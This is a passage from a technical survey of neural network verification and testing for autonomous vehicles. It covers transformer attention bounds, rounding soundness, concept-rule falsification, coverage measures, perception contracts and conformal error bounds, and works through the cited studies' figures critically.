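CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, which adds a further difficulty. Transformers use attention, a step that combines information from different parts of the image. *Precise Verification of Transformers* gives its formula:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

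The network calculates Q, K and V from the image, and d is a fixed number. The product Q·Kᵀ contains a score for every pair of image parts. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the weights determine how much each part contributes. Attention multiplies quantities that depend on the image by each other, whereas a ReLU network's fully connected and convolutional layers multiply such quantities by trained constants. A linear program can only approximate attention's products and the exponentials in the softmax.

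*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reduces the error from this approximation. Suppose three image parts have the values 3, 1 and 0, and each score lies between 0 and 0.69, so its exponential lies between 1 and 2. The largest possible weight of each part is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. Bounding each weight separately gives an upper limit of 0.5 · 3 + 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 2 for the weighted average. The average cannot reach 2, because the first two weights would both have to be 0.5 and the third would have to be zero, which is impossible when its exponential is at least 1.

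Raising a part's score increases the average only if its value is above the current average. The maximum therefore occurs when the parts with the highest values have their highest scores and all others have their lowest. With three parts, this leaves four cases to compare instead of the eight corners of the box. The largest average occurs when only the first part has its highest score, and it equals (2 · 3 + 1 · 1 + 1 · 0)/4 = 1.75. This limit is low enough to prove that the average stays below 1.9, but the limit of 2 is not.

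Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can do better using only the range of each score. Improving further requires information about how the scores vary together. Their method produced proofs for a larger share of images on attention models for handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. These tasks are much simpler than those CLIP handles, so the results do not suggest that a proof about CLIP's entire image encoder is close.

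*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also searches for the largest ε for which a transformer remains robust. A similar search is useful for concept properties. If the proof fails on the chosen box, a user could shrink the box until the proof succeeds and report its size, rather than just reporting the failure.

For now, extracting a rule from a large model is much easier than proving it. Gopinath and colleagues looked for activation rules in CLIP that predict whether it classifies a photograph of a car or truck correctly. They recorded 263,168 values per image from one layer and extracted rules in 81 seconds. CLIP correctly classified all 277 training images that met the rule for correct answers, but only 67.0% of the test images that met it. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, or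 67.1%, so the rule did no better than predicting that CLIP would classify every image correctly. With so many values and so few images, a decision tree can easily find patterns that occur by chance.

### Exact arithmetic and deployed arithmetic

The constraints above assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the exact output, and practically sound if they are correct for the output the deployed program computes. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, and they argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

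The problem was already known in 2020, when *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* presented methods for efficiently finding inputs on which two verifiers' guarantees fail because of rounding.

Rounding error is easier to bound when the head is linear. For a sum of n products, added in any order, the error is at most n·u/(1 − n·u) times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. With n = 512 and 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴ and the limit is about 0.003% of that sum. An engineer can loosen the nine class conditions by this amount so that the proof includes every embedding that the deployed head might label "truck". With 16-bit numbers throughout, u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit rises to about 33%, which is too large to be useful.

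Rounding in the encoder matters less for a proof over an embedding box than for a proof that starts from pixels, which has to account for rounding in every layer. A proof over the box covers every vector in it, including any that the deployed encoder produces by rounding. Rounding can still move an embedding into or out of the box, so software that checks whether a photograph is covered has to use the embedding the deployed encoder calculated.

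The solver rounds too, and solvers like SCIP normally accept a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by a tiny amount. For a linear program, an independent checker can recheck the final chain of inequalities with exact fractions.

### Searching for violations of concept rules

When developers can't prove that a specification holds, they can search for violations instead, which is called falsification. Failing to find a violation proves nothing, but any violation the search finds is an actual image, unlike a counterexample in an embedding box.

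Dankworth and colleagues apply this approach to rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They connect concept probes to the network and calculate the rule's truth value with fuzzy logic. Suppose the network's confidence is 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign. In Gödel logic, the value of the condition is min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8, and the value of the rule is max(1 − 0.8, 0.95) = 0.95. The attack repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the rule's value most, within a limit on the total change. If the confidence for stop sign falls to 0.1 and the confidences for red and octagonal stay the same, the rule's value falls to 0.2 and the rule is broken.

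They compare this with an ordinary attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which tries only to change the label. A violation of the rule must have a wrong label and also keep the concepts "red" and "octagonal", so no more outputs can count as violations than as successes for the ordinary attack. This can make violations harder to find. On German traffic signs, PGD changed the label of 94% of images for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and the attack on the rules changed 69%.

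Dankworth and colleagues then retrained their networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. As a control, they used attacks that increased, rather than reduced, satisfaction of the rules. The table gives the F1 scores of networks that had first learned from traffic signs with a coloured rectangle revealing the class. M3 is another convolutional network.

| Network | Before retraining | PGD attack | Attack that breaks rules | Control attack |
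|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The researchers conclude that attacking the rules removes such biases better than PGD does, but the advantage is at most 0.020, and for ResNet-8 it is smaller than the variation between training runs. Retraining with PGD produced nearly all the improvement, and so did the control attack, which pushed the images in the opposite direction. The experiment also lacks a group retrained only on clean images, so we cannot tell how much the attacks contributed.

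Retraining with the rule-breaking attack gave about the same accuracy on ordinary traffic signs as retraining with PGD, with a lead of 0.020 for ResNet-8 and at most 0.007 for the other networks. It also made the networks much more resistant to PGD attacks they had not seen in training, raising F1 scores on attacked images from between 0 and 0.11 to between 0.66 and 0.94. However, retraining with PGD protected some networks much better. The vision transformer scored 0.866 after retraining with PGD, compared with 0.689 after retraining with the rule-breaking attack.

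The method was less stable in one case, VGG-16 trained on handwritten digits. Several retraining runs with the attacks on rules failed to converge, and the average F1 score fell from 0.992 to 0.913. A developer who uses this method should therefore compare the original network with the retrained one before replacing it.

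## Measuring how much has been covered

Concept coverage measures how many of the safety requirements a proof deals with, region coverage measures how many photographs fall inside the proof's region, and condition coverage records whether anyone has tested the model in rain or at night. A successful proof does not establish any of these, and each needs its own count.

### Concept coverage

To measure concept coverage, an engineer lists all the safety requirements, notes which concepts each one needs, and marks the concepts that passed their tests. The table does this for an invented car, using invented weights that reflect how much harm a violation could do.

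| Requirement | Concepts needed | Failed concept | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decelerate at a stop sign | stop sign | none | 2 |
| Decelerate at a red traffic light | traffic light, red | none | 2 |
| Decelerate if a vehicle ahead shows brake lights | vehicle, brake light | none | 2 |
| Decelerate if a pedestrian is on the road | pedestrian, road | pedestrian | 4 |
| Decelerate behind a vehicle on a wet road | vehicle, wet road | wet road | 3 |
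| Decelerate if a pedestrian is on a crossing | pedestrian, crossing | pedestrian | 4 |

Seven of the nine concepts passed, so concept coverage is 78%. But only three of the six requirements (50%) can go to the verifier, because a single failed concept blocks a requirement, and "pedestrian" blocks two. Those three carry 6 of the total weight of 17, or 35%. Both requirement figures are more informative to a safety engineer than concept coverage.

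Requirements that combine many concepts are the most likely to be unusable. If 90% of concepts pass and failures are independent, a requirement with three concepts has a 73% chance of being usable (0.9³). A strength predicate such as "wheels > ears" needs both of its concepts to pass, so both should be counted.

Choosing the weights takes judgement, but there are precedents. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) ranks classification errors in traffic by severity. Mistaking a pedestrian for background gets the highest penalty, followed by mistaking a vehicle for background.

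Developers can raise concept coverage to 100% by deleting the requirements that fail. In the running example, 37 of the 72 truck predicates passed the filter for CLIP, and only those 37 went to the verifier. Coverage is therefore 51% of the original list but 100% of the list sent to the verifier. The list should be settled before testing and preferably come from outside the development team, for example from traffic law. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a dissertation on safe driving, presents a specification language that captures 76% of the rules in the Virginia driving code. If an assessor used that code as the list, about a quarter of the rules would count against coverage before anyone tested a concept, because the language does not capture them.

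### Region coverage

Region coverage needs photographs that played no part in choosing the region. For "truck implies wheels > ears", a tester runs held-out photographs through the network, keeps those that it labels "truck", and checks whether all 512 embedding entries lie within the limits of a box where the proof succeeded:

region coverage = held-out images inside a proved region / held-out images to which the requirement applies

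If 300 of 500 such images lie inside, region coverage is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 64%.

A short calculation shows why this figure can be very low for boxes drawn around training images. Consider a single embedding entry. Suppose the n training images and the new image are independent draws from the same source, and no two of them have exactly the same value for this entry. Each of the n + 1 values is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new image has the largest value with probability 1/(n + 1). It has the smallest value with the same probability. The chance that it falls outside the observed range is therefore

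1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) = 2/(n + 1).

Over 512 entries, the expected number outside the range is 1,024/(n + 1), even if the entries depend on each other, because expected values still add.

| Training images in the box | Chance per entry | Expected entries outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 512 |
| 50 | 3.9% | 20 |
| 190 | 1.0% | 5.4 |
| 2,100 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 20,479 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

A new image is inside the box only if every entry is within its limits. The chance that at least one entry is outside can't exceed the expected number of entries outside, so a box around 2,100 images should contain at least 51% of new images on average, and a box around 20,479 at least 95%. For 50 images, this bound gives no information. If the entries varied independently, the box around 2,100 images would contain about 61% of new images, but the box around 50 would contain only about one in a billion. Real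 entries are correlated, so an unusual photograph probably has several entries outside their limits at once, while many ordinary ones have none. The true share for small boxes is therefore likely to be higher than one in a billion, though still low.

The running example has the same conflict between proof and coverage. A box around a whole class of about 2,100 images would contain a good share of new photographs, but the solver found violations in it. Dividing the trucks among 11 boxes made the violations smaller. If the images were spread evenly, each box would hold about 190, and the embedding of a new truck would have about five entries outside its box's limits. The only boxes without violations each contained a single embedding, so a new photograph would almost never fall inside one.

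For CLIP, the boxes extended γ standard deviations either side of the average. If each entry follows a normal distribution, a new image has on average 411 of its 512 entries outside the box for γ = 0.25, 162 for γ = 1 and 23 for γ = 2. Even the widest box therefore probably contains few photographs, and the proofs failed in the narrowest one.

The calculation for the ResNet18 depends on three assumptions:

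- The images are independent and come from the same source. Ten photographs of one truck count for less than ten photographs of different trucks, and a box drawn from daylight images will probably miss more night images than the formula predicts.
- Values do not repeat. The ResNet18's entries cannot be negative, so if a training image has a zero in some entry, the lower limit is zero and no new image can fall below it. Only the upper limit can then fail, which halves the chance to 1/(n + 1). If this were true of all 512 entries, the expected number outside would be 0.24 for 2,100 images and 10 for 50. An entry is zero only when its feature is absent from every position in the picture, so someone would have to count how many entries this affects.
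- The new images pass the same selection as the old ones. If a box contains only correctly labelled trucks, the result applies only to new trucks that the network also labels correctly.

### Condition coverage

Operating conditions multiply quickly. With twenty conditions, such as weather, road surface and time of day, and three possible values for each, there are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 combinations. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, therefore propose k-projection coverage, which considers only k conditions at a time. For k = 2, the data must contain every combination of values for every pair of conditions. There are 190 pairs with nine combinations each, or 1,710 cells to fill. For k = 3, there are 1,140 triples with 27 combinations each, or 30,780 cells. (The paper prints 10,260, which does not match its own formula.)

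Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues give a small example with three conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and road shape (straight or curvy). Weather and surface combine in 9 ways, weather and road shape in 6, and surface and road shape in 6, which makes 21 cells. The paper once misprints this total as 14 but uses 21 in a later calculation. Each image fills one cell per pair of conditions, so an image of a straight stone road in the sun and one of a curvy tarmac road in the rain together fill 6 cells, or 29%. Adding an image of a curvy mud road under cloud raises coverage to 9 cells, or 43%.

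Nine well-chosen images can fill all 21 cells, although there are 18 full combinations. The nine could include mud in the rain, a curve in the rain and a curve on mud without including a curvy mud road in the rain. A fault that appears only when all three occur together would then go unnoticed at 100% pair coverage. Choosing k = 3 would require an image of that combination, but in the larger example it would also require 18 times as many cells.

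The method can also require several images per cell. In another example, six images cover only three combinations of three conditions, each with three values. They fill 9 of 27 pair cells, or a third. If every cell needs four images, the requirement rises to 108 and the six images contribute 18, because each counts toward three cells, so coverage falls to a sixth. Experts can require more images for dangerous combinations and exclude combinations that cannot occur.

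Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka prove that, for k = 3 with weights, choosing the fewest scenes that fill every cell is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their prototype for a network that detects cars ahead uses integer programming to propose the next scene and image-synthesis software to produce it.

Every image needs a label for every condition. The score also depends on who wrote the list of conditions, because a condition that nobody thought of cannot lower the score.

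### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, an older approach that needs neither a list nor labels, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. The testing tool DeepXplore used it in 2017. The measure resembles code coverage in ordinary software, where a line that no test executes may hide a bug.

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, argues that neuron coverage depends on the implementation and cannot show whether the test scenes are complete. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues add that one neuron's activation usually has little connection with the network's output. Unlike a line of code, a neuron has no specified job, and engineers can only try to work out after training what it responds to.

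Full neuron coverage does not guarantee that a test set will reveal a fault. Suppose a classifier mislabels every truck, and the test set contains no trucks. Images of cars may activate the neurons that respond to wheels and metal, and images of ships may activate those that respond to long, rectangular objects. The test set could then activate every neuron and still miss the fault. How closely neuron coverage and fault detection are related in practice has to be determined empirically.

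Supporters of structural measures have responded by making the count more demanding. Despite their criticism, Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues propose one such measure themselves, which applies k-projection to neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ patterns of active and inactive neurons, but only 130,560 cells when neurons are taken two at a time. They argue that neurons near the output respond to high-level features, so combinations of them represent scenarios that do not depend on anyone's list of conditions. Such a measure has the advantage that it could reveal variety in the data that no expert had named, but it does not identify which situations are missing.

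Another defence of structural coverage is that tests designed to raise it find adversarial examples. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka reply that this benefit may shrink with newer training methods that provably limit the effect of small input changes. Even where the benefit remains, it is stronger evidence for the search method than for the coverage percentage as a measure. The three researchers still regard structural testing as complementary to their own measure, because it examines the network, while their measure examines the data.

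### Scene graphs

Weather and road surface describe a scene as a whole, but many traffic rules depend on where other vehicles are. A scene graph records this by using nodes for vehicles, lanes and signals, and edges for relations such as "in", "left of" or "within 4 to 7 metres". Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *S3C*, use such graphs to measure coverage in four steps:

1. Build a scene graph for each image.
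2. Simplify it by leaving out details that should not matter.
3. Put images with the same simplified graph into one class.
4. Calculate how much of the relevant set of classes the dataset contains.

One can test whether the classes are useful by taking new images on which a driving network fails and calculating the share that belong to classes absent from the training data. Toledo plots this share against the number of classes. The number of classes matters because a scheme that put every image in its own class would reach 100% without being informative. A good scheme has a high share with few classes. In a simulation study of vehicles with cameras, Woodlief and colleagues found that their method separated the inputs that cause failures better than existing techniques did. Their work with open datasets showed both potential and shortcomings. *STADA* (2026) extends the approach from single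 scenes to requirements about sequences of events, and generates tests for them.

In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) defined 18 traffic situations by hand, each as a small graph. Examples include one vehicle following another and a "cut-out", in which a vehicle leaves its lane and exposes the one ahead. A program then checked whether any part of a scene's graph matched one of the 18. They compared 17,000 scenes from the Argoverse 2.0 dataset, recorded in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator.

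| Situation | Share of Argoverse scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Opposite traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

A cut-out at an intersection occurred in about six of the simulated scenes. A yes-or-no measure would count it as covered, although it was 27 times as common on real roads as in the simulation. The simulator also left gaps within situations, such as too few vehicles in a neighbouring lane travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second.

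Node coverage was 62% across the two datasets. This seems to be the share of road users that belong to at least one of the 18 situations. If so, the other 38% fit none of them, and the list is incomplete. The graphs also leave out weather and light, so a foggy night and a clear afternoon with the same traffic produce the same graph. The graphs can therefore complement a list of operating conditions but not replace it.

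### Errors in the labels and graphs

Mühlenstädt and Bause build their graphs from lane maps and tracked positions. In a simulator, a program can read the positions and relations directly, as the generator in *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) does for CARLA. For ordinary camera images, a model has to infer them, and every error it makes carries over into the coverage figure. Toledo uses vision-language models for this, but the difficulties that this same kind of model has with spatial relations may be the reason for testing.

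Labelling errors tend to make coverage look too high. Suppose none of 1,000 images shows a wet road, but the labelling model wrongly marks 1% of dry roads as wet. About ten images will be labelled "wet", and the dataset will appear to cover wet roads. If 100 of the images show night, the cell for "wet road at night" will contain one false entry on average. Requiring several images per cell helps only if the required number exceeds the likely number of errors. Nearly empty cells contain few enough images that people can check every one by hand.

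In *SCOUT* (2025), the coverage measurement also depends on the vehicle's own internal representations. The method fine-tunes a large vision-language model on a small labelled dataset, uses it to label a much larger one, and then trains a small model to predict those labels from the vehicle's representations. This saves computation because the small model never processes the raw sensor data. But if the vehicle's encoder has lost the difference between wet and dry roads, the small model cannot recover it. The tool could then report the wrong road condition in the same cases where the vehicle fails to recognise the actual one.

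### Tests generated from written requirements

A tester can generate images that match a requirement instead of searching a dataset for them. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) start from if-then requirements, for example that if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the network must not accelerate. They label the training images with the terms in the condition and fine-tune Flux, a text-to-image model, on the images that meet it. The tuned model generates new images for the condition, and a program checks whether the tested network's output satisfies the rest of the requirement.

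The evaluation used 23 requirements across four datasets: six for handwritten digits, six for portraits of people with glasses, seven from the Virginia driving code and four for animals in ImageNet. To check the images, the researchers generated 100 for each requirement in the first three datasets and repeated this ten times. On average, 91.9% of the images met the condition, according to classifiers trained to recognise each term. For the driving requirements, the average was 82.3% and the lowest value was 65%. Some of the mismatches were classifier errors.

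Mozumder and colleagues then ran 1,000 generated tests per requirement, again ten times. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements in these three datasets. The researchers inspected samples of failures wherever fewer than 90% of tests passed, and report false-positive rates below 11.5%. However, they calculated these rates as a share of all generated tests, not of the reported failures. One requirement was that the car accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. All 30 failures they inspected for it showed a vehicle that close, so none was a real violation. The false-positive rate was still only 11.3%, because most tests passed.

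The image generator had apparently not learned the distance. When the researchers removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from its training data, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and that image did not meet the condition either. This requirement should probably not count among the 17.

Some failures showed a problem with the requirement. The driving network often failed to decelerate for a red or yellow light, but the lights in the inspected images were far down the road. The researchers suggest adding a distance limit, such as "within 25 meters". In the separate experiment on animals, three ImageNet classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of tests. When all three failed on an insect, they often named a flower, as with a picture of a moth on a daisy.

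Generated tests can fill cells that a dataset leaves nearly empty. The rarest combinations in the study occurred in fewer than 1% of training images. But the generator learns from those few images, and the mix of features in its pictures closely followed that of the training data. If all the wet roads in the data are motorways, the generated ones may be too. Mozumder and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much of each condition their tests cover.

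### Reading the measures together

A high value on one of these measures is weak evidence of a high value on the others. For example, every concept may pass its test while the proofs hold only in boxes around single images.

Gaps in the data do not reliably show where a model is weak. *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined a network that detects pedestrians in simulated images. Types of pedestrian that were rare in the data were not always weak spots for the network, and some weak spots did not correspond to any gap in the data. Condition coverage therefore shows which conditions lack evidence, but only tests can show how the model performs under them.

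Region coverage depends on the mix of conditions in the held-out images. Suppose 950 of 1,000 held-out photographs were taken in daylight and 50 at night, and the proved region contains 80% of the daylight photographs but only 10% of the night ones. Overall coverage is then 76.5%, which hides the low coverage at night. Calculating coverage separately for each condition reveals the difference, but the estimate for a rare condition is rough. With 5 of 50 night photographs inside the region, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%.

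## Using the result in a whole system

A proof that "truck" implies wheels > ears concerns one image at a time. A wrong label causes a crash only if it leads to a wrong command and the car cannot recover in time. To prove that this will not happen, engineers need models of the controller and of how the vehicle and its surroundings respond, along with a description of the errors that perception makes. The strength predicate provides none of these. It does not even limit how often the label is wrong, since a network could call every bus a truck and still satisfy it.

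### From a network property to a system property

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, divide the proof for a whole system into three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe with any component that meets a requirement Φ, stated in physical units such as metres.
2. Prove that any network with a property Ξ, stated in the network's own scaled numbers, meets Φ once its inputs and outputs are converted.
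3. Prove that the actual network has property Ξ.

Interactive theorem provers, in which a person guides a machine-checked proof, are good at the first step, and neural network verifiers are good at the third. Neither suits the second step, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for it the embedding gap. Their tool, Vehicle, translates a single specification for both kinds of program.

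They demonstrate it on a car in a crosswind on a straight road 6 metres wide. A neural controller receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position, x_now and x_before, and outputs a change c in its sideways velocity. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The requirement Φ on the controller is:

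if x_now and x_before both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then |c + 2·x_now − x_before| < 1.25

The expression 2·x_now − x_before is the position the car would reach next if it kept moving as before. Wind can shift the true next position by up to 1 metre from c + 2·x_now − x_before. Sensor errors can add 3 · 0.25 = 0.75 metres, because x_now counts twice and x_before once. The car therefore stays within 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres of the centre, which is the distance to the edge of the road.

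With a sensor error of up to 0.5, the sum would be 3.75 and the proof would fail. If a camera and a perception model supply the position, someone has to justify the 0.25 bound. In principle, a verifier could derive it from the network and a mathematical model of the camera. However, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifiers generally handle only networks of modest size and that realistic sensors are hard to model. Researchers have therefore developed ways to describe perception errors from data.

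### Perception contracts

A perception contract assigns to each true state of the vehicle a set of outputs that perception may return. Let h(x, e) be the output of perception in state x and environment e. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract M for a set R of states that the vehicle should never leave and a set E′ of environments. It has to satisfy two conditions:

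- For every x in R and every e in E′, the output h(x, e) belongs to M(x).
- If the vehicle is in R and perception returns any value in M(x), the next state is also in R.

A vehicle that starts in R stays there as long as the environment stays in E′. In the crosswind example, M(x) contains every reading within 0.25 of the true position. A contract can also allow larger errors in some states than in others, which helps if a camera estimates position well near the centre of a lane but badly at its edge.

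Mitra, Hsieh and colleagues have built such contracts from data for vision-based lane keeping and automated landing. Because the contract replaces the network in the analysis, engineers can use established methods to prove the second condition, that the vehicle is safe if perception satisfies the contract. The first condition, that perception does satisfy it, is supported by test evidence rather than proof, since nobody has checked every image the camera could produce.

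*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses both the data and the safety requirement to refine a contract step by step. The paper applies its algorithm to an aircraft landing on a runway, with 6 state variables, and a drone flying through a series of gates, with 12. The algorithm returns the states and environments in which the manoeuvre is safe. It also found conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon.

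The algorithm can find low sun only if the data include it. If they don't, the measured errors are too small and the contract is too narrow, but the system proof still succeeds. The proof is technically correct because E′ never included low sun, but the aircraft cannot automatically detect that it has left E′. Watson and colleagues add that a contract cannot be used to calculate how safe the system is when perception violates that contract.

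### Error rates for each scenario

Watson and colleagues replace the network with a table of how often it makes each error. Their main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to the line. The researchers divide distance into five classes and heading into three, which gives 15 states. They add a failure state for when the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off its direction.

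For each lighting condition e and true state s, they count how often the network outputs each estimate y, and divide by the total:

α_e(s)(y) = C_e(s, y) / Σ C_e(s, y′)

Combining these rates with the controller and a model of the aircraft's movement gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one time step. These probabilities define a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain's size does not depend on the size of the network.

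Earlier work had used a single table for all lighting conditions. Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 964 bright images correctly and put 44 in one particular wrong heading class, compared with 499 and 621 for dark images. Watson and colleagues therefore built separate models for bright and dark scenarios, each lasting 20 time steps. The next table shows the highest probability of failure over two scenarios if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the position named.

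| Lighting | Centred and straight | Far right of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One model for pooled images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The pooled model gives a failure probability of 30.7%, which is about ten times the correct figure for a bright taxiway and just over half the correct figure for a dark one.

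The second example is a simulated model car, one-tenth of full size, that steers with a laser scanner. Its scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight stretches of track. From a good starting position, the failure probability was at most 6.9% for four right turns, 33.8% for four left turns and zero for four straight stretches. For a right turn, two straights and a left turn, the bound was 51.4%, higher than for four left turns, so the order of the scenarios matters. The model assumes that the car always knows what kind of track it is on, which a real car would have to perceive.

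Nobody can list in advance every order in which light and dark will alternate, so Watson and colleagues add a proof rule for unpredictable sequences. Let φ be a condition on the probabilities of the starting states. They write {φ} C {φ} {ε} if, from any start that satisfies φ, scenario C ends in failure with probability at most ε, and the probabilities after a run without failure satisfy φ again. The rule is:

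if {φ} Cᵢ {φ} {ε} holds for every scenario Cᵢ, any sequence of k scenarios fails with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The rule works because the vehicle gets through each scenario with probability at least 1 − ε and enters the next one with φ still true.

A small example has two states with probabilities x₁ and x₂ and a failure probability of 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂. Let φ require that neither probability exceed 0.7. The worst start is x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, which gives ε = 0.17. (The paper prints 0.15, which is too low.) Two scenarios then fail with probability at most 1 − 0.83², or 31%. For the two vehicles, the rule gives these limits:

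| Permitted scenarios | ε | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, bright only | 0.01 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| Aircraft, bright or dark | 0.306 | 30.6% | 51.8% | 83.9% | 97.4% |
| Car, right or straight | 0.13 | 13.0% | 24.3% | 50.2% | 75.2% |
| Car, any segment | 0.74 | 74.0% | 93.2% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These limits can be far above the real risk. For four right turns, the rule gives 42.7%, while a direct calculation gives 6.9%. Watson and colleagues advise treating all their error probabilities with caution because the models are simplified. Comparing scenarios is still useful and suggests, for example, that the car should not race on tracks with left turns until engineers have improved it.

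The model also treats the measured rates as exact. In the published part of the bright table, at least 239 images show an aircraft turned to one side, and the network never classified it as turned to the other. The model therefore treats this error as impossible, although its true rate could be as high as 1.2% (95% confidence). An error with a 1% chance at each step would occur at least once in about a third of 40-step runs. The model also draws each step's error independently, whereas glare on a real camera may cause the same error many times in a row.

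An expert has to name the conditions and supply images for each one. If nobody names fog, the proof rule covers every order of bright and dark but no sequence that includes fog. Adding fog images to the bright set would not help, because the model would average them with the bright images, as the pooled model does with bright and dark ones.

### Error bounds with a stated probability

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to calculate a bound that the next error will probably not exceed. Suppose an engineer measures a perception model's error 99 times. If the next error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted by size. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest measured error. In general, for N measurements and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the kth smallest measured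 error, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The method does not assume any particular error distribution.

Errors within one drive depend on each other, so the method has to treat each whole run as a single measurement. A single bound for the entire run would also be wasteful if errors are large in only a few states, for example when high speed blurs the camera image. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore introduced a separate bound for each region of the state space. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, developed the method further. It has four steps:

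1. Divide the state space into regions, and divide α among them so that α₁ + … + α_M = α.
2. For each region, record the largest perception error that each run produces there.
3. Use conformal prediction to calculate an error bound ηᵢ that holds throughout a new run in region i with probability at least 1 − αᵢ.
4. Calculate every state the vehicle can reach if all errors stay within these bounds, and check that none is unsafe.

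The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the αᵢ, which is α. So if the last step finds no unsafe state, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − α.

Geng, Waite and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from blurred 400-by-600-pixel images. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calculate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With α = 5% and seven regions, errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of the test runs. The sets of reachable positions had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an older method that sets a bound for each time step. Smaller sets make it easier to prove that the car avoids unsafe states.

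The improvement took 256 hours of computation instead of 48. With only two regions, the sets were also larger than those of the older method. The researchers point out that the older method kept to its bounds in only 94.2% of test runs, but the difference is 20 runs in 2,000, which could be due to chance.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration runs and later runs come from the same distribution, with the same controller. If engineers change the controller, the car visits different states, so they have to collect new runs. The blurred images, which the researchers describe as a test under distribution shift (a change in conditions), differ from the images used to train the network. The calibration and test runs contain the same blur, so the experiment does not show what happens if conditions change after calibration.

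A condition that is missing from the calibration data can invalidate the guarantee. If 10% of later drives take place at night and none of the calibration runs did, the bounds could fail on every night drive and hold on 95% of the rest, which is only 85.5% of drives overall. Including night drives in the right proportion does not ensure that the bounds hold at night. If night drives make up 1% of all runs, the bounds could fail on every one of them and still meet a 95% guarantee. Calculating a separate bound for night drives would solve this, but it requires enough recordings of them.

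Some regions of the state space may also contain no data. Geng, Waite and colleagues join each empty region to the neighbouring region with the lowest error bound. This is the least cautious choice of neighbour, because it applies the lowest available bound to a region where nothing is known about the errors. They describe the method as an initial approach.

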